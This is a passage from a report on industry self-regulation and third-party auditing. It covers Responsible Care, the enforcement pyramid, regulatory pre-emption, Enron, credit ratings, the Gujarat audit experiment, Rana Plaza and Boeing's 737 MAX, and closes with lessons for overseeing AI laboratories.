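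The test was possible because of an unusual public record, the Toxic Release Inventory run by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Since 1987, American factories above a certain size have had to report their releases of toxic chemicals to it. King and Lenox used the reports for 1987 to 1996 from 3,606 chemical plants belonging to about 1,500 firms. In 1990, 130 of these firms were members of Responsible Care. The members were large and owned roughly a third of the plants.

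Comparing pounds of emissions would have been misleading, because a pound of arsenic is far more dangerous than a pound of rubbing alcohol and large plants emit more than small ones. King and Lenox therefore gave each of 246 chemicals a weight according to its toxicity. They then estimated how much a plant of a given size would normally emit in its branch of the industry:

$$E^*_{it} = \alpha_{jt} + \beta_{1jt}\,s_{it} + \beta_{2jt}\,s_{it}^2$$

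Here $E^*_{it}$ is the expected toxicity-weighted emissions of plant $i$ in year $t$, and $s_{it}$ is the plant's size, measured by its number of employees. The other terms are estimates for the plant's branch $j$ in that year. Each plant's score was the gap between its actual and expected emissions, put on a common scale. A positive score meant that a plant was dirtier than expected for its size and type.

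Large and well-known companies were more likely to belong to Responsible Care, as were companies with dirtier plants than others in their sector. Members then improved their scores more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox compared each firm only with itself over time, the difference was no longer statistically significant, but this test is weak because it relies only on the few firms that joined or left between 1990 and 1996. King and Lenox advise caution about claiming that the programme did harm, but they found no sign that it helped.

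Over the same period the industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half. Improvement across the industry sped up after 1990, but members kept improving at about their earlier pace, so the acceleration came from companies outside the programme. King and Lenox suggest, as one explanation, that Responsible Care drew critics' attention towards non-members. Lenox attributed the long-run improvement mainly to public pressure and more efficient production, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). An industry could cite a real decline in emissions as evidence for its voluntary programme even if the programme had contributed nothing.

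The main difficulty in these comparisons is that companies chose whether to join. The programme would look worse than it was if companies joined because they found pollution hard to reduce and wanted help, and better if they joined to get credit for cleaning up they would have done anyway. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tackled this problem in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013), using data on 3,278 plants and 1,759 firms from 1988 to 2001.

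They look for something that pushed a company towards joining but did not itself change pollution at the plant under study. If, for example, local rules force Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, Responsible Care costs Dow less, since it must make some of the improvements anyway, and Dow becomes more likely to join. Membership would also cover Dow's Louisiana plant, where the New Jersey rules do not apply. If membership reduces pollution, plants like the one in Louisiana should get cleaner relative to similar plants whose owners had no such reason to join.

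In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, a working-paper version of the study with a somewhat smaller sample, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger compared 2,735 plants and found that membership did not reduce pollution per employee on average. In several versions of the analysis, members' plants raised their toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee by 7–9% relative to similar plants outside the programme. The average plant in the sample was reducing this figure by 6% a year, so the increase would cancel roughly a year's progress. The programme appeared to help a small group of plants, while a much larger group got worse.

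In the same paper, the apparent advantage of Responsible Care members in cutting air pollution disappeared once the comparison allowed for differences between their plants and others in size, products and past pollution. In the raw figures, air pollution intensity fell by 11.8% a year among members between 1990 and 2000, and by only 2.6% a year among non-members. Past pollution matters because companies with very dirty plants often still have cheap improvements to make.

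The method assumes that what a company learns while cleaning up one plant does not make its other plants cheaper to clean. This is questionable, because companies move engineers and equipment between sites. But if Dow applied lessons from New Jersey in Louisiana, the improvement would tend to appear in the study as an effect of Responsible Care, so the assumption is unlikely to explain why the study found no benefit. Measurement is a more serious worry, because a plant's number of employees is only a rough guide to its output.

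Economists still disagree about how well voluntary programmes work. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) describe some studies that find them quite effective at reducing pollution and others that find them useless or worse. But the two main pollution studies of Responsible Care before it had outside checks, using different methods, both found that members did no better than non-members.

### Accidents and outside certification

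Responsible Care also had a code on process safety, and its record there looks better. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) found that membership reduced accidents, using data on 2,963 plants from 1988 to 2001 and a similar method to account for companies' choice to join.

The same programme, with the same lack of inspectors, seems to have worked for accidents but not for pollution. This could be because accidents and pollution harm different people. An explosion destroys a company's equipment and injures its staff, and accidents cost the American chemical industry $3–5 billion a year, according to Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's slides, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* Managers who learned how to prevent accidents at a CMA meeting therefore had good reason to apply the lesson at their own plants.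 Routine air pollution mostly harms people outside the company, so a manager could save money by ignoring good advice on emissions from the same meeting. This fits Ofcom's view that self-regulation depends on the industry's incentives matching the public interest.

By 2002 the industry had changed the programme. An industry representative told the Duke Chronicle that a modernised management system had replaced the old codes, and that members now had to follow a security programme with third-party verification. From 2005 every member had to be certified by an independent third party. Evaluations that end in 2001 cannot show whether these changes repaired the programme. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* compares accidents before and after the change at members' plants and similar non-member plants, using data on 1,460 facilities from 1995 to 2010. Even with a good comparison group,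 the effect of certification is hard to separate from that of the new security programme, because both applied to the same companies from nearly the same time.

Certifying a management system also differs from measuring emissions. A certifier can confirm that a company sets targets, assigns staff to them and reviews the results, even if the company has chosen easy targets. A fixed limit on emissions would prevent this, but a trade association of competing firms would have trouble agreeing on one.

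Andrew King later took a favourable view of the reforms. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, he cites a federal report for the claim that his research with Lenox helped Responsible Care achieve its promise. He adds that effective programmes discipline their members through pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation, and assess compliance impartially, often with outside checkers. King has an interest in the success of reforms his own work prompted, but his conditions follow from the earlier study, in which he and Lenox concluded that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders", people who can investigate a company and have no stake in protecting it.

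### The enforcement pyramid

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite gave the best-known account of how such penalties and voluntary effort can work together. They drew a regulator's options as a pyramid. At the base, the regulator persuades and advises. If the company does not respond, the regulator sends a warning letter, then imposes a civil penalty, then prosecutes, then suspends the company's licence, and finally revokes it. The regulator moves back down when the company begins to cooperate.

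The pyramid is wide at the bottom because most cases should end there. Ayres and Braithwaite thought companies obey the law for mixed reasons. Punishing every lapse wastes money and makes willing managers resentful, while relying only on persuasion lets cynical companies exploit the regulator. A regulator that starts with persuasion and escalates when that fails can deal with both kinds of company without knowing in advance which is which.

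A regulator that can impose severe penalties can start gently, because a company that knows it could lose its licence will take a friendly visit seriously. Intermediate measures are just as important, because a regulator that can only advise a company or close it will rarely close it, and companies know this. The SEC had that problem with the stockbrokers' association before 1975.

A second pyramid applies the same idea to a whole industry. The government first invites the industry to regulate itself. If the results are poor, it moves to what Ayres and Braithwaite call enforced self-regulation, in which each company writes its own rules, a public authority approves them, and breaking them is an offence. The next step is conventional rules with penalties at the regulator's discretion, and the last makes the penalties automatic. Responsible Care was at the base of this pyramid, with no agency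 ready to escalate if members ignored the codes. General pollution law applied to the members, but it did not enforce their promise to do more than the law required.

Ayres and Braithwaite also worried that regulators could become too friendly with the companies they deal with repeatedly. Their remedy was to give public interest groups the same information as the regulator, a seat in its negotiations, and the power to take legal action if the regulator fails to act. After reviewing Responsible Care's weaknesses, Gunningham (1994) recommended this kind of three-sided approach for the chemical industry in *Policing Pollution*, a report to Australia's Criminology Research Council.

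The pyramid works best when the regulator and the company meet often and a first offence does limited damage. If the first serious failure could be another Bhopal, a regulator cannot wait to see how the company responds to a warning. Escalation also takes political will, and a legislature that has told an industry to regulate itself may not be paying attention years later when the scheme begins to fail.

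Jodi Short and Michael Toffel tested part of this theory in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010). They studied American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Some of these had committed to audit themselves and disclose their violations to the EPA, which offered reduced penalties in return. Short and Toffel asked which facilities then improved their compliance.

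Facilities were more likely to keep the commitment when regulators were watching them and their competitors closely. They were less likely to keep it if they had made it under an explicit threat of punishment or had a long record of violations. The findings on monitoring and threats are compatible if frequent inspection reassures willing managers that competitors cannot cheat, while managers under direct threat promise whatever will get the inspector to leave. Facilities were not assigned to inspection at random, so the link between inspection and keeping the commitment could partly reflect which facilities regulators chose to inspect.

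In the model of DeMarzo and colleagues, the possibility of government action makes a self-regulator enforce more. Short and Toffel's data refine this model by showing that a general expectation of inspection helped, but a demand aimed at one facility tended to produce an empty promise. They conclude that self-regulation cannot replace conventional enforcement. The facilities that most needed to improve were among the least likely to do so voluntarily.

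### How much safety an industry offers to avoid a law

The CMA had reasons other than safety to want a voluntary programme. The handful of sulphuric acid producers who founded it in 1872 wanted protection from harmful regulation, and according to King and Lenox the association was still strongly committed to keeping government out. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's working paper cites a study by Givel, who read the association's confidential documents and argued that Responsible Care was a publicity effort to stave off regulation.

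*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) shows how such an effort can succeed and still benefit the public. In its economic model, companies first decide how much to restrain themselves. Citizens then decide whether to campaign for a law, which takes time and money. If they campaign, the political process determines how strict the law will be. The companies anticipate this and offer just enough voluntary restraint that citizens decide a campaign is not worthwhile.

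The following illustration uses invented numbers that do not come from the paper. Let $s$ be the level of safety, with zero for none, and suppose that the public's benefit is

$$B(s) = 100s - 50s^2.$$

Each extra unit of safety helps the public a little less than the one before. Suppose that a campaign would certainly produce a law requiring $s = 0.8$, and would cost the public 12. The law gives a benefit of 48, which leaves 36 after the cost of the campaign. The industry can avoid the law with any offer that also leaves the public with 36, so it solves

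$$100s - 50s^2 = 36, \quad \text{which gives} \quad s = 1 - \sqrt{0.28} \approx 0.47.$$

The public is as well off as it would have been after a campaign, although safety is well below the legal level. The industry saves the cost of raising safety from 0.47 to 0.8, and nobody spends anything on politics.

The result changes if the scheme makes campaigning harder. An industry with a respected programme may find it easier to persuade legislators that a law is unnecessary, so campaigners have to spend more to win. If the cost of a campaign doubles to 24, the law's net value to the public falls to 24, and the industry needs to offer a safety level of only about 0.28. The scheme has then made the public worse off by weakening the threat of a law, which would have led the industry to offer more. If a campaign cost more than 48, the industry would not need to offer anything.

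Concealment leaves the public even worse off. Suppose the campaign again costs 12 and the industry promises 0.47 but delivers only 0.2, and nobody can tell. The public receives 18, half of what it expected, and has no reason to start the campaign that would have left it with 36.

| Situation | Cost of a campaign | Safety level | Public benefit after any campaign cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign leads to a law | 12 | 0.80 | 36 |
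| Voluntary scheme avoids the law | 12 | 0.47 | 36 |
| Scheme doubles the cost of a campaign | 24 | 0.28 | 24 |
| Scheme promises 0.47 and secretly delivers less | 12 | 0.20 | 18 |

Maxwell and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, self-regulation that heads off a law leaves companies and citizens at least as well off as before, once the costs of political influence are included. The illustration suggests that the most important conditions are that the public can see how much safety it is getting and that the scheme does not raise the cost of seeking a law later.

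The illustration also treats the public as one person who pays for the campaign and gets all the benefit. Campaigners are usually a small group, and most of the benefit goes to people outside it. If the campaigners get only half the benefit but pay the full cost of 12, the law is worth 12 to them. The industry can then satisfy them with a safety level of about 0.28, the same as when the cost of a campaign doubled. A community that suffers most from pollution but cannot organise would have even less influence on the offer.

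Some evidence supports the part of the model about threats. Maxwell and colleagues used membership of conservation groups as a measure of demand for regulation, and found that companies reduced toxic releases more where membership increased. This measure of the threat is indirect, because places with many conservationists may differ in other ways that also reduce pollution. But the finding helps explain why emissions fell across the whole chemical industry while Responsible Care members did no better than the rest, since non-members also faced the prospect of stricter law.

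King and Lenox describe a mechanism that resembles concealment. When companies respond to public pressure in their own ways, they reveal something about themselves, and critics can concentrate on the worst. A shared code makes the companies look more alike. King and Lenox call this a "smoke screen", and it works only while outsiders cannot measure what each company does. Outsiders could measure toxic releases because a federal law had created the Toxic Release Inventory before Responsible Care existed.

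### Do voluntary efforts reduce the demand for law?

In the model, people who see a voluntary effort become less interested in a law. Malhotra and colleagues tested this assumption with experiments on three groups that can press for environmental rules: voters, government officials, and political activists reached with help from Audubon, the bird conservation organisation. In each experiment the researchers gave participants information about voluntary environmental programmes and measured their support for stricter government regulation.

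Fairly modest voluntary programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek stricter rules, and the effect was strongest when every company in an industry took part. This is direct evidence that political pre-emption can occur. The results for activists and officials are especially important because they decide whether a campaign starts and whether a bill advances. Malhotra thinks the same may happen outside environmental policy, and suggests in his account for Stanford GSB that circuit breakers, which halt share trading during a crash, may head off a tax.

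Kim, Macey and Underhill (2023), in *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?*, found a much smaller effect among ordinary citizens. They ran two experiments using real corporate programmes and legislative proposals, with more than 2,800 participants chosen to resemble the American population. They registered their plans in advance.

The first experiment concerned bottle bills, which require a refundable deposit on drinks containers. Some participants read about Coca-Cola's pledges on plastic waste and others did not. Separately, some learned that the company supported such a bill, some learned that it opposed one, and the rest learned nothing about its position. Both statements were true, because Coca-Cola had taken different positions in different places. The pledges improved participants' opinion of the company's morality and credibility, but they did not significantly affect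 support for the bills or make Coca-Cola meaningfully better at persuading people for or against one.

Kim and colleagues designed their second experiment around conditions that should have made opinions easy to change. They chose neonicotinoids, insecticides that harm bees, because few people have firm views about them and Malhotra and colleagues had found their largest effect on this subject. Participants read about Walmart's voluntary efforts, with an endorsement from the campaign group Friends of the Earth, and everyone also read arguments against regulation. Support for regulation rose by about 3 points out of 100 in the comparison between groups.

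The researchers found evidence of two opposing effects. People who read about Walmart's efforts were more likely to believe that the problem was already being solved, a belief associated with less support for a law. They were also less likely to think Walmart would oppose the law, which was associated with more support. Kim and colleagues infer that voluntary efforts change public opinion little overall because these effects roughly cancel out.

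They also repeated the earlier test of a voluntary scheme that a whole industry joins, and found no effect across all participants. Among those who passed a check that they had taken in the information, support for regulation fell by less than 2 points out of 100, a drop that was only marginally significant. The failure to reproduce the original effect weakens the claim that voluntary schemes turn voters against regulation.

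Kim and colleagues did not study activists or officials, so their findings do not weaken the results for those groups. They say their experiments reveal little about companies that lobby regulators directly, or about whether voluntary efforts lead activists to press companies instead of seeking laws. Officials were the industry's audience both in the chemical industry's 1872 origins and in the oil industry's 1991 request to the offshore regulator. A scheme could delay a law by persuading a few committee members, even if most voters had never heard of the scheme.

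Neither set of experiments measured the effect on a real bill. Reading a short text and answering questions is very different from voting in a legislature, where members hear from opponents and have limited time for any subject. The effect could be larger there, because a voluntary scheme gives busy legislators a reason to do something else first, or smaller, because campaigners are there to attack the scheme.

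### Carrying the results over to AI laboratories

Chemical plants are easier to study than AI laboratories. King and Lenox had ten years of public emissions data from thousands of plants, most of them outside the Responsible Care programme. They note that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. Only a few companies build frontier AI, and if all of them join a scheme, researchers will have no non-members to compare them with. AI also has no record like the Toxic Release Inventory that measures each company's safety performance in the same units every year. If an AI scheme were as weak as the early Responsible Care, its weakness could therefore take longer to detect.

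The split between accidents and pollution may be more relevant to AI than the average result. Some AI failures, such as the theft of a valuable model, mainly hurt the laboratory, and companies have good reason to prevent these without a law. Others mainly hurt outsiders, as when criminals use a company's model to defraud people who have never dealt with it. The chemical evidence suggests that a voluntary scheme without penalties would work better against the first kind. A large enough disaster would hurt both the laboratory and the public, but a company can lose no more than it owns, so it has too little reason to prevent harm far greater than its own value.

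Responsible Care members were already subject to pollution statutes, inspectors and public reporting, while AI laboratories have had much less outside oversight. Finding no effect from a voluntary programme on top of strong law does not rule out a larger benefit where there is little law, since even a weak standard could then be the only one. But the facilities in Short and Toffel's study, which were regulated under the Clean Air Act, kept their promises best where inspection was frequent. This suggests that commitments made where nobody inspects are the least likely to last.

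The experiments are the hardest to apply to AI, because people have had decades to form views about pollution, whereas their views on AI may still be changing quickly, in either direction. The model of Maxwell and colleagues needs less adjustment, because it depends on the cost of seeking a law and on what the public can observe. For instance, if a national scheme led Congress to displace state laws, campaigners who might have won in a single state would have to win in Congress instead. This would raise the cost of a campaign, and in the illustration a higher cost cut the industry's offer from 0.47 to 0.28.

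## Inspectors paid by the companies they inspect, from Enron in 2001 to the Boeing 737 MAX

Responsible Care eventually required its members to hire outside certifiers, but an outside checker may still depend on the company it checks. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) wrote in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that the audited company hired its own auditor in every third-party audit market they knew of. Such an auditor is in the same position as the boiler maker's engineer, and the people who rely on the report usually cannot tell how thoroughly the auditor checked.

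Accountants, credit rating agencies, garment factory auditors and Boeing's own engineers have all been paid by the companies they inspected, often with official approval. In the Indian state of Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues changed this arrangement for half the plants in an experiment and measured the results.

### Enron and the accountants who reviewed each other

Since the 1930s, American law has required public companies to have an outside accounting firm check their published accounts. By 2001, five firms audited nearly all the large public companies. Arthur Andersen audited Enron, a Houston energy trader. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen $25 million for the audit and $27 million for consulting and other work.

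Enron used partnerships, some run by its finance chief, to keep debts and losses out of its accounts. In February 2001, partners at its auditor, Andersen, discussed whether to keep such a risky client, noted that fees from Enron could reach $100 million a year, and kept it. Carl Bass, a member of Andersen's internal standards group, had objected to some of Enron's accounting. Enron complained about him, and Andersen took him off its Enron work. Enron went bankrupt that December, after Andersen staff had destroyed large numbers of Enron documents.

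To catch bad audits, accounting firms that audited public companies had reviewed each other every three years since the late 1970s, under a private oversight board that the profession funded. Deloitte reviewed Andersen in 2001 and approved its quality controls. No large firm had ever failed such a review. A firm that gave a rival a failing review could expect that rival, or one of the few other large firms, to review it in turn, whereas an INPO team answered to a permanent institute.

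In January 2002, after discussions with the large accounting firms, the SEC chairman proposed a new private body to discipline accountants. The existing oversight board voted to dissolve itself in protest. Congress might have settled for the private plan, but in June the telephone company WorldCom, another Andersen client, admitted to an enormous fraud. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act became law in July.

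The act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit corporation. The SEC oversees it, appoints its members, and approves its rules and budget. Accounting firms must register with the PCAOB to audit public companies. It inspects the largest firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years, and it can fine a firm or bar it from auditing public companies. Public companies fund the PCAOB through a compulsory fee, so an accounting firm cannot threaten to withhold the money.

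Congress left the relationship between company and auditor largely intact. Independent directors must now choose the auditor, the auditor cannot sell many kinds of consulting to a company it audits, and the partner in charge must change every five years. But the company still pays the auditor and can keep the same firm indefinitely. Three former SEC chairmen had testified in favour of requiring companies to change audit firms, as Duflo and colleagues note, but Congress did not adopt the idea.

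It is hard to judge from the PCAOB's findings how much it has improved audits. In its 2023 inspections, staff found that in nearly half of the audits they examined, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. Staff tend to select risky audits, so the figure doesn't measure the error rate across all audits, and a rise could mean worse auditors or stricter inspectors. The figure is still some evidence that the inspectors are more willing to find fault than the firms were when they reviewed each other.

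### Credit ratings before 2008

A credit rating agency grades a bond by how likely the borrower is to repay, with AAA as the top grade. Agencies once sold their ratings to investors, but from the 1970s the large ones charged the companies that issued the bonds. The SEC recognised a few agencies from 1975, and financial rules let banks hold less capital against highly rated bonds. This guaranteed demand for the recognised agencies' ratings, but nobody in government routinely checked whether the ratings were accurate.

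Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled home loans into packages and needed AAA grades to sell them. If an analyst at one rating agency doubted that a package deserved AAA, the bank could take it to a more compliant competitor. Keller Scholl, a policy analyst, describes this practice in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, an opinion piece about proposals to license private verifiers for AI.

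An example with invented numbers shows that choice alone can inflate ratings, even if every agency is honest. Suppose that a package does not deserve AAA, but each of three agencies would mistakenly give it that grade 30% of the time, independently of the others. An agency chosen at random makes the mistake 30% of the time. A bank that can consult all three and publish only the best result gets its AAA with probability

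$$1 - 0.7^3 \approx 0.66.$$

If the agencies also become more lenient to win business, so that each gives AAA half the time, the probability that at least one of the three gives it rises to $1 - 0.5^3 \approx 0.88$.

The official inquiry into the 2008 financial crisis found that 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's rated AAA in 2006 were later downgraded. Honest error explains part of this, because few people expected house prices to fall nationwide. But Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors, that rated the same companies. Their ratings differed more where the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake, which a shared mistake about house prices would not explain.

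New York's attorney general reached an agreement with the rating agencies in 2008 that required issuers to pay up front, so that an agency would earn something even if the bank rejected its grade. In 2010 the US Senate voted for a board that would assign agencies to certain securities, but the final law only ordered a study, and the SEC never introduced assignment. The largest penalties came later, when Standard & Poor's agreed to pay $1.4 billion in 2015 and Moody's $864 million in 2017. Scholl argues that because the penalties came years later and were too small to threaten an agency's survival, they could not outweigh the market share that a strict agency would have lost in the boom.

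### The Gujarat experiment

Gujarat's High Court introduced compulsory environmental audits in 1996 because government inspections were failing to control pollution. Certain highly polluting plants had to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution, and sent a report to the state's Pollution Control Board. Auditors needed technical qualifications and recertification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for false reports.

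Nobody involved trusted the results. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, although taking and analysing the samples at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000 rupees. Many auditors had evidently not taken all the measurements they reported. The board barely used the reports. Industry sued unsuccessfully to have the audit requirement abolished, arguing that the board did not follow up on the reports.

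Duflo and colleagues worked with the board on an experiment that covered the audits for 2009 and 2010. It included all 473 eligible plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. They randomly chose about half the plants for a new system with four changes:

- **Assignment.** The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
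- **Payment.** The auditor received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- **Back-checks.** Staff from engineering colleges returned without warning to repeat a random 20% of the auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The colleges could not compete for these plants' audits.
- **Pay for accuracy.** In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the back-checks earned more.

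The accuracy score compared each audit reading $a_p$ for pollutant $p$ with the back-check reading $b_p$, and divided the gap by $\sigma_p$, the usual spread of back-check readings for that pollutant:

$$\Delta_p = \frac{a_p - b_p}{\sigma_p}.$$

The researchers averaged these gaps separately for water and air, then averaged the two results. A score of zero meant the readings agreed overall, and a negative score meant the auditor had reported too little pollution. In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average payment stayed at 45,000.

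Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked some plants under the old system, where auditors did not know this could happen. The legal limit for airborne particles was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors reported 93% of these plants as within the limit, and 73% as between 75% and 100% of it, but the back-checks found that 59% were over it. Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal.

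The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. It did not eliminate them, since the treated plants' audits still contained more readings just under the particle limit than the back-checks did. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as legal at a plant under the new system than at one under the old. The improvement therefore did not come only from better auditors volunteering for the better-paid work.

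A separate survey about six months after the last audits found that the treated plants also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Water pollution accounted for most of the difference, and the effect on air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group also increased the estimate, which fell to 0.11 when the researchers capped the top 1% of readings.

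The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed, because the reductions came from the dirtiest plants. The board's penalties explain this. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where a reading was less than one and a half times the limit, but in more than 70% where it was over ten times the limit. In the year before the experiment, about one plant in ten had lost its power or water at least once. An accurate report was therefore a serious threat to a very dirty plant, but a much smaller one to a plant slightly over the limit. In Bovens's terms, the auditor supplied the facts on which the board based the consequences.

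The experiment tested the four changes together, so it cannot establish how much each contributed. Reported pollution at treated plants jumped at the start of the second year, when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that the money mattered. Auditors under the old system also became more accurate after a surprise back-check. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. Without random assignment, auditors still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even if someone checks their readings. A well-paid auditor who faces no back-checks can skip the sampling and keep the fee or share it with the plant.

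They estimated the cost at about $1,300 per plant and the benefit at about $7,300, though the second figure relies on strong assumptions about the damage pollution causes. The study also lasted only two years, and back-checkers who meet the same auditors for a decade might start to collude with them. About 30% of plants did not submit an audit each year. Honest auditors cannot close that gap, because the dirtiest plants have the most reason to stay out.

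### Garment factories and the collapse of Rana Plaza

Many clothing brands pay private "social auditors" to check working conditions at the factories they buy from. In 2012 a fire at a factory in Pakistan killed hundreds of workers, some trapped by locked exits and barred windows. Auditors had certified the factory weeks earlier under a respected standard that prohibited both hazards.

Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, give this case as a reason to study auditors. They analysed nearly 17,000 audits of almost 6,000 suppliers in 66 countries, all by one large auditing company. Auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid for the audit than when the brand did. They also reported fewer when a team member had audited the factory before, when the team had less experience or training, and when it was all male.

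These results add to the Gujarat experiment because money explains only one of them. Short and colleagues argue that returning auditors tend to look for what they found last time and come to see the factory as its managers do. Experience in the job differs from familiarity with one factory. Managers told the researchers that experienced auditors learn, for instance, how to detect child labour when the children are absent on the day of the visit.

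But nobody repeated the audits at these factories, so the study measures the violations auditors reported, not the violations that existed. A team that reports more violations may be more thorough or just more inclined to record trivial ones. Factories that pay for their own audits may also have fewer problems to find. The Gujarat experiment addressed both problems with back-checks and random assignment, and it also found more lenient reports when the audited company chose and paid the auditor.

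On 24 April 2013 Rana Plaza, an eight-storey building in Bangladesh that housed five garment factories, collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people. Large cracks had appeared the day before and an engineer had called the building unsafe, but factory managers ordered their workers back in. Auditors had visited at least two of the factories before the collapse. Their checks did not cover the building's structure, which shows that even a truthful audit can miss the worst danger if the standard omits it.

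The brands responded with two schemes. More than 200 companies, mostly European, joined the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, a contract with trade unions. Its safety inspector was independent of companies and unions, and the Accord published the inspection reports with a repair schedule for each factory. The brands had to make sure factories could afford the repairs and stop buying from any factory that refused to make them. A committee with equal numbers of brand and union representatives supervised the scheme. Unions could take a brand to binding arbitration, which they did twice, and one of the brands settled by agreeing to pay $2.3 million towards repairs.

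Walmart, Gap and other mainly North American companies founded the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety instead. It also inspected factories, published results and cut off suppliers that refused to make repairs, and its board included outsiders. But no union was a party to the agreement, so none could take a member company to arbitration.

By the end of 2018 the Accord and the Alliance both reported that their factories had completed around nine-tenths of the required repairs. These similar results are weak evidence about whether the Accord's legal force made a difference, because the two schemes shared many factories and used similar engineering standards, so the Alliance may have benefited from repairs that the Accord had compelled. Intense publicity and the presence of a stricter rival may also have kept the Alliance's members from doing less. The stronger argument for the Accord is that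 someone outside the company could force a brand to act if it stopped paying attention. Both schemes dealt mainly with fire and building safety, and left wages and working hours to ordinary social audits.

### Boeing employees who acted for the government

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify an airliner's design before the aircraft can carry passengers. The FAA has long delegated much of the technical work, because manufacturers employ far more specialists in their own aircraft than it does. In 2005 it restructured this system and gave manufacturers more authority. At Boeing, employees called authorised representatives examined the company's designs on the FAA's behalf. Boeing selected them, paid them and managed their careers.

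Two new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. In both crashes, a faulty sensor triggered software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down until the pilots lost control. The software relied on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) is the fullest account of the delegation, and traces what authorised representatives knew about MCAS. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated unexpectedly, and judged the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume a response within four seconds. Four representatives knew of this test, but the committee found no evidence that any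 of them told the FAA.

In 2013 Boeing staff planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might lead to more certification work and pilot training. A Boeing employee authorized to act as the FAA's representative agreed to the plan. In 2015 a representative asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, but Boeing kept the design and the FAA did not hear of the concern. The next year, Boeing gave MCAS more power to move the aircraft's tail at low speeds. Within hours of Boeing approving that change internally, FAA officials who did not know about it gave the company permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual.

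Some of these representatives noticed the right problems, as Bass had at Andersen, but their warnings went no further than their employer. In many cases this broke no rule, because nothing required a representative to pass such information on. Pressure was also common. In a 2016 Boeing survey of its representatives, 39% of respondents reported "undue pressure" and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

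Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote the account, and the committee's Republican members called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But its factual findings rest largely on Boeing's and the FAA's own documents. A stronger objection is that the FAA had delegated work to industry for decades while flying became much safer, so delegation alone cannot explain the crashes. Returning all the work to the FAA would not have been enough either. The committee describes cases in which FAA managers overruled their own engineers in Boeing's favour, including one about lightning protection on another aircraft. In a draft survey of the agency's safety staff, 49% of respondents believed that safety concerns would not be addressed.

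Earlier penalties had not changed Boeing much either. In 2015 it paid $12 million to settle FAA cases, some of which involved representatives who had promoted the company's interests. It faced up to $24 million more if it broke the agreement, while its gross profits from 2010 to 2015 exceeded $80 billion.

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. The FAA must now approve each representative, and managers who interfere with a representative's work face penalties. Manufacturers must tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including those that can act without a pilot's command, and their employees have legal protection if they report safety violations. But Congress kept delegation, and Boeing still employs the representatives. In 2024, an expert panel created by the act reported that Boeing had reorganised the representatives' management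 and made retaliation against them less likely but still possible.

### Who assigns, pays, re-checks and punishes

| | Who assigned the checker | Who paid | Who re-checked | Who could punish the checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditors before 2002 | Client company | Client company | Another accounting firm | The profession, the SEC and courts |
| Auditors after 2002 | Client's independent directors | Client company | PCAOB | PCAOB, the SEC and courts |
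| Rating agencies before 2008 | Bond issuer | Bond issuer | Nobody routinely | Mainly courts, years later |
| Gujarat, old system | Plant | Plant | Almost nobody | Pollution board, in principle |
| Gujarat, new system | Researchers, at random | Central pool | Engineering colleges | Pollution board, plus lower pay for inaccuracy |
| Boeing's representatives | Boeing | Boeing | FAA, in part | Boeing and the FAA |

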